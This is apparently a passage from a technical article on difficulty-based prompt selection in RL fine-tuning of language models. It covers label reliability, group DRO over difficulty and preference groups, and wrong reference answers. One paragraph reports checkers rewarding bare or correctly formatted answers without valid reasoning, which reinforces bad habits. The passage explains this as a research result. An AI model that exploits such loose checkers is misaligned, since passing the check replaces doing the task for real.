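Qwen3-4B had probably also failed every time on the hardest prompts in GSM8K. Before training, it solved 409 of 1,000 prompts less than a quarter of the time, so there were probably enough complete failures to fill the hardest tenth. But these are grade-school problems, and the model reached 84% test accuracy after training on those 409 alone. A prompt that the model never solves at first can still give a useful signal once the model has improved on others. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, improving on other problems may not have been enough to start solving its hardest ones.

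When difficulty is measured also matters. Pikus and colleagues measured it once, whereas many methods that favor medium prompts keep updating their estimates. A prompt with a 10% success rate at the start may reach 50% during training, while one that starts at 50% may soon become too easy. An offline rule that picks hard prompts and an online rule that picks medium ones can therefore select similar prompts.

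Online rules can also choose prompts that are too hard. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), targeting prompts with a 50% success rate worked better than targeting 30%, which selected too many prompts the model couldn't solve, or 70%, which selected too many it always solved. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps prompts of intermediate difficulty.

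*DARE* (2026) avoids a hard cutoff by choosing a prompt with estimated failure rate $d$ with probability proportional to

$$\left[d(1-d)\right]^{\kappa/2}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$, a prompt the model fails half the time is about eight times as likely to appear in a batch as one it fails 90% of the time. Easy prompts stay in training, which reduces the risk that the model forgets how to solve them, and hard prompts remain available for when the model improves.

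### How reliable are difficulty labels?

With only a few answers per prompt, luck has a large effect on which prompts are labeled hard. A model that solves a prompt 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent these labels are, using a model with half a billion parameters and 1,023 math prompts. They counted a prompt as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then repeated the measurement and compared the sets of hard prompts, dividing the number of prompts in both sets by the number in at least one. With 8 to 16 answers per prompt, this agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 answers per prompt.

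Chakma and colleagues re-examined a claim that some hard prompts are "unlearnable" because a model hardly improves on them even though it occasionally solves them. They found that the model's success rate on these prompts rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for prompts labeled learnable and 38.0 for easy ones. The earlier research had excluded prompts that never earned a reward in training, but Chakma and colleagues sampled 128 answers for each of 218 such prompts and found that the model solved 116 of the prompts at least once.

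Another option is to turn a hard prompt into one the model can solve. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates hard problems and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

### Group DRO over levels of difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts by how well the current model does on them. The method tracks how often at least one of eight answers to each prompt is correct, and sorts prompts by that rate into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Prompts change bins as the model improves, but only after their rate clearly crosses a boundary, so that noise doesn't move them back and forth.

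The first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin $b$ and multiplies the advantages of all prompts in the bin by $e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a cap. It doesn't change how often the model sees each prompt. Because $S_b$ is an average, a rare bin can gain as much weight as a common one.

Their second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes for each prompt, while keeping the average at four. If $v_b$ measures how noisy the gradient is in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the bin's share of the prompts, the number of answers that minimizes the overall noise is

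$$n_b = 4 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

For two bins of equal size with noise levels of 1 and 9, this allocation gives two answers per prompt in the first bin and six in the second. The algorithm learns an approximate version of it during training.

Three models were trained on 14,100 math problems. The table shows the share of test problems, across several benchmarks, for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

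| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 5 to 7 points at every size. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. In the main experiment, Panaganti and colleagues compare the two methods only with standard GRPO, so it isn't clear that the methods beat simply choosing prompts with a pass rate near 50%.

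Prompt-GDRO may be doing something similar. Early in training, its weights favored prompts that were more solvable than the average prompt in the data, probably because it weights bins by GRPO's training loss rather than their failure rate. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the advantages are zero, and the loss is only a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The least solvable bin therefore doesn't necessarily have the highest loss, which keeps the method from putting all its weight on prompts the model never solves.

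### Group DRO over people's preferences

Developers also train models on people's choices between two answers, and here the groups can be people instead of difficulty levels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, applies the logistic loss to the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the current and the starting model, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute this loss separately for each group and minimize the largest, with weights that adapt as in group DRO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO as well, but it is unrelated to the algorithm above.) On survey questions with answers from several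 countries, it improved results for the worst-off group and narrowed the gaps between groups.

Suppose that 90% of people always prefer answer A and the other 10% always prefer B. Ordinary training makes the model favor A with probability 0.9, which gives the groups losses of 0.11 and 2.30. Minimizing the larger loss moves the probability to 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the model has no preference. The model can satisfy both groups only if the prompt shows which group is asking, as in the method of Ramesh and colleagues. A group whose members disagree among themselves will keep gaining weight, as a group with wrong labels does.

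### Wrong answers among the hardest prompts

A prompt with a wrong reference answer looks hard because the checker rejects every correct solution. If 1% of the prompts in a pool have wrong reference answers that the model never reproduces, all of them can end up in the hardest tenth and make up 10% of it.

GSM8K's test set suggests that this happens in practice. To make GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version from 2025, Vendrow and colleagues ran several leading models on the 1,319 questions and inspected the 219 where at least one model's answer differed from the recorded one. They removed 110, mostly because the question was ambiguous, and corrected the answers to 10 others. More than half of the questions that looked hard for these models were faulty. The researchers did not inspect the other 1,100 questions, so the comparison with easy ones is incomplete.

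GRPO is less vulnerable to wrong reference answers than methods such as Just Train Twice. If no sampled answer matches the wrong reference, the prompt only wastes computation, but occasional matches do harm. If the model gives the wrong reference answer 5% of the time, about a third of its groups will contain both matching and non-matching answers, and in most of those a single wrong answer will get an advantage of about 2.5. A checker that misreads some formats has a similar effect, since it rewards whichever answer is in the right format.

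Hard prompts can also do harm when their reference answers are correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a separate model on each of ten problems from every difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many lowered accuracy sharply, sometimes below that of the starting model. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with the correct number, 40, but no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. Other harmful problems involved answers that didn't match the question, inconsistent formats and calculation errors. Ten problems per level are too few to show how common such faults are, but they do show how rewarding a few lucky answers can reinforce bad habits.

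### Can easy data replace hard data?

If hard problems are expensive to label and more likely to have wrong answers, a developer might do better with easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data when the test questions are hard:

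$$\frac{\text{accuracy after easy data} - \text{accuracy without training}}{\text{accuracy after hard data} - \text{accuracy without training}}$$

For example, if accuracy is 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 59% after training on easy data, the easy data gives 90% of the benefit of the hard data. In the experiments, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. The experiments used prompting with examples, simple classifiers and light fine-tuning, all of which mostly draw on what a model already learned in pretraining.

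Later work supports this only in part. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six data sets by how thousands of language models had answered them, instead of by human judgments such as grade level. They found that generalization between difficulty levels was often limited, and that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty.

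In reinforcement learning, whether it helps to focus on hard prompts depends on whether easy prompts still give a signal. The same calculation applies to the GSM8K results of Pikus and colleagues, including those for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models. The test set covers all difficulties, so it doesn't measure performance on hard problems alone.

| Model | Gain, easiest tenth | Gain, hardest tenth | Share recovered | Mixed groups, easiest tenth |
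|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 21% | 8% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 40% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 91% | 21% |

Training on its easiest prompts gave Llama 91% of the benefit because it still got many of them wrong. This is in line with Hase and colleagues' results. The stronger models nearly always solved their easiest prompts, so there was little variation in reward for GRPO to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning has this problem less, since a correct answer to an easy question still has some loss.
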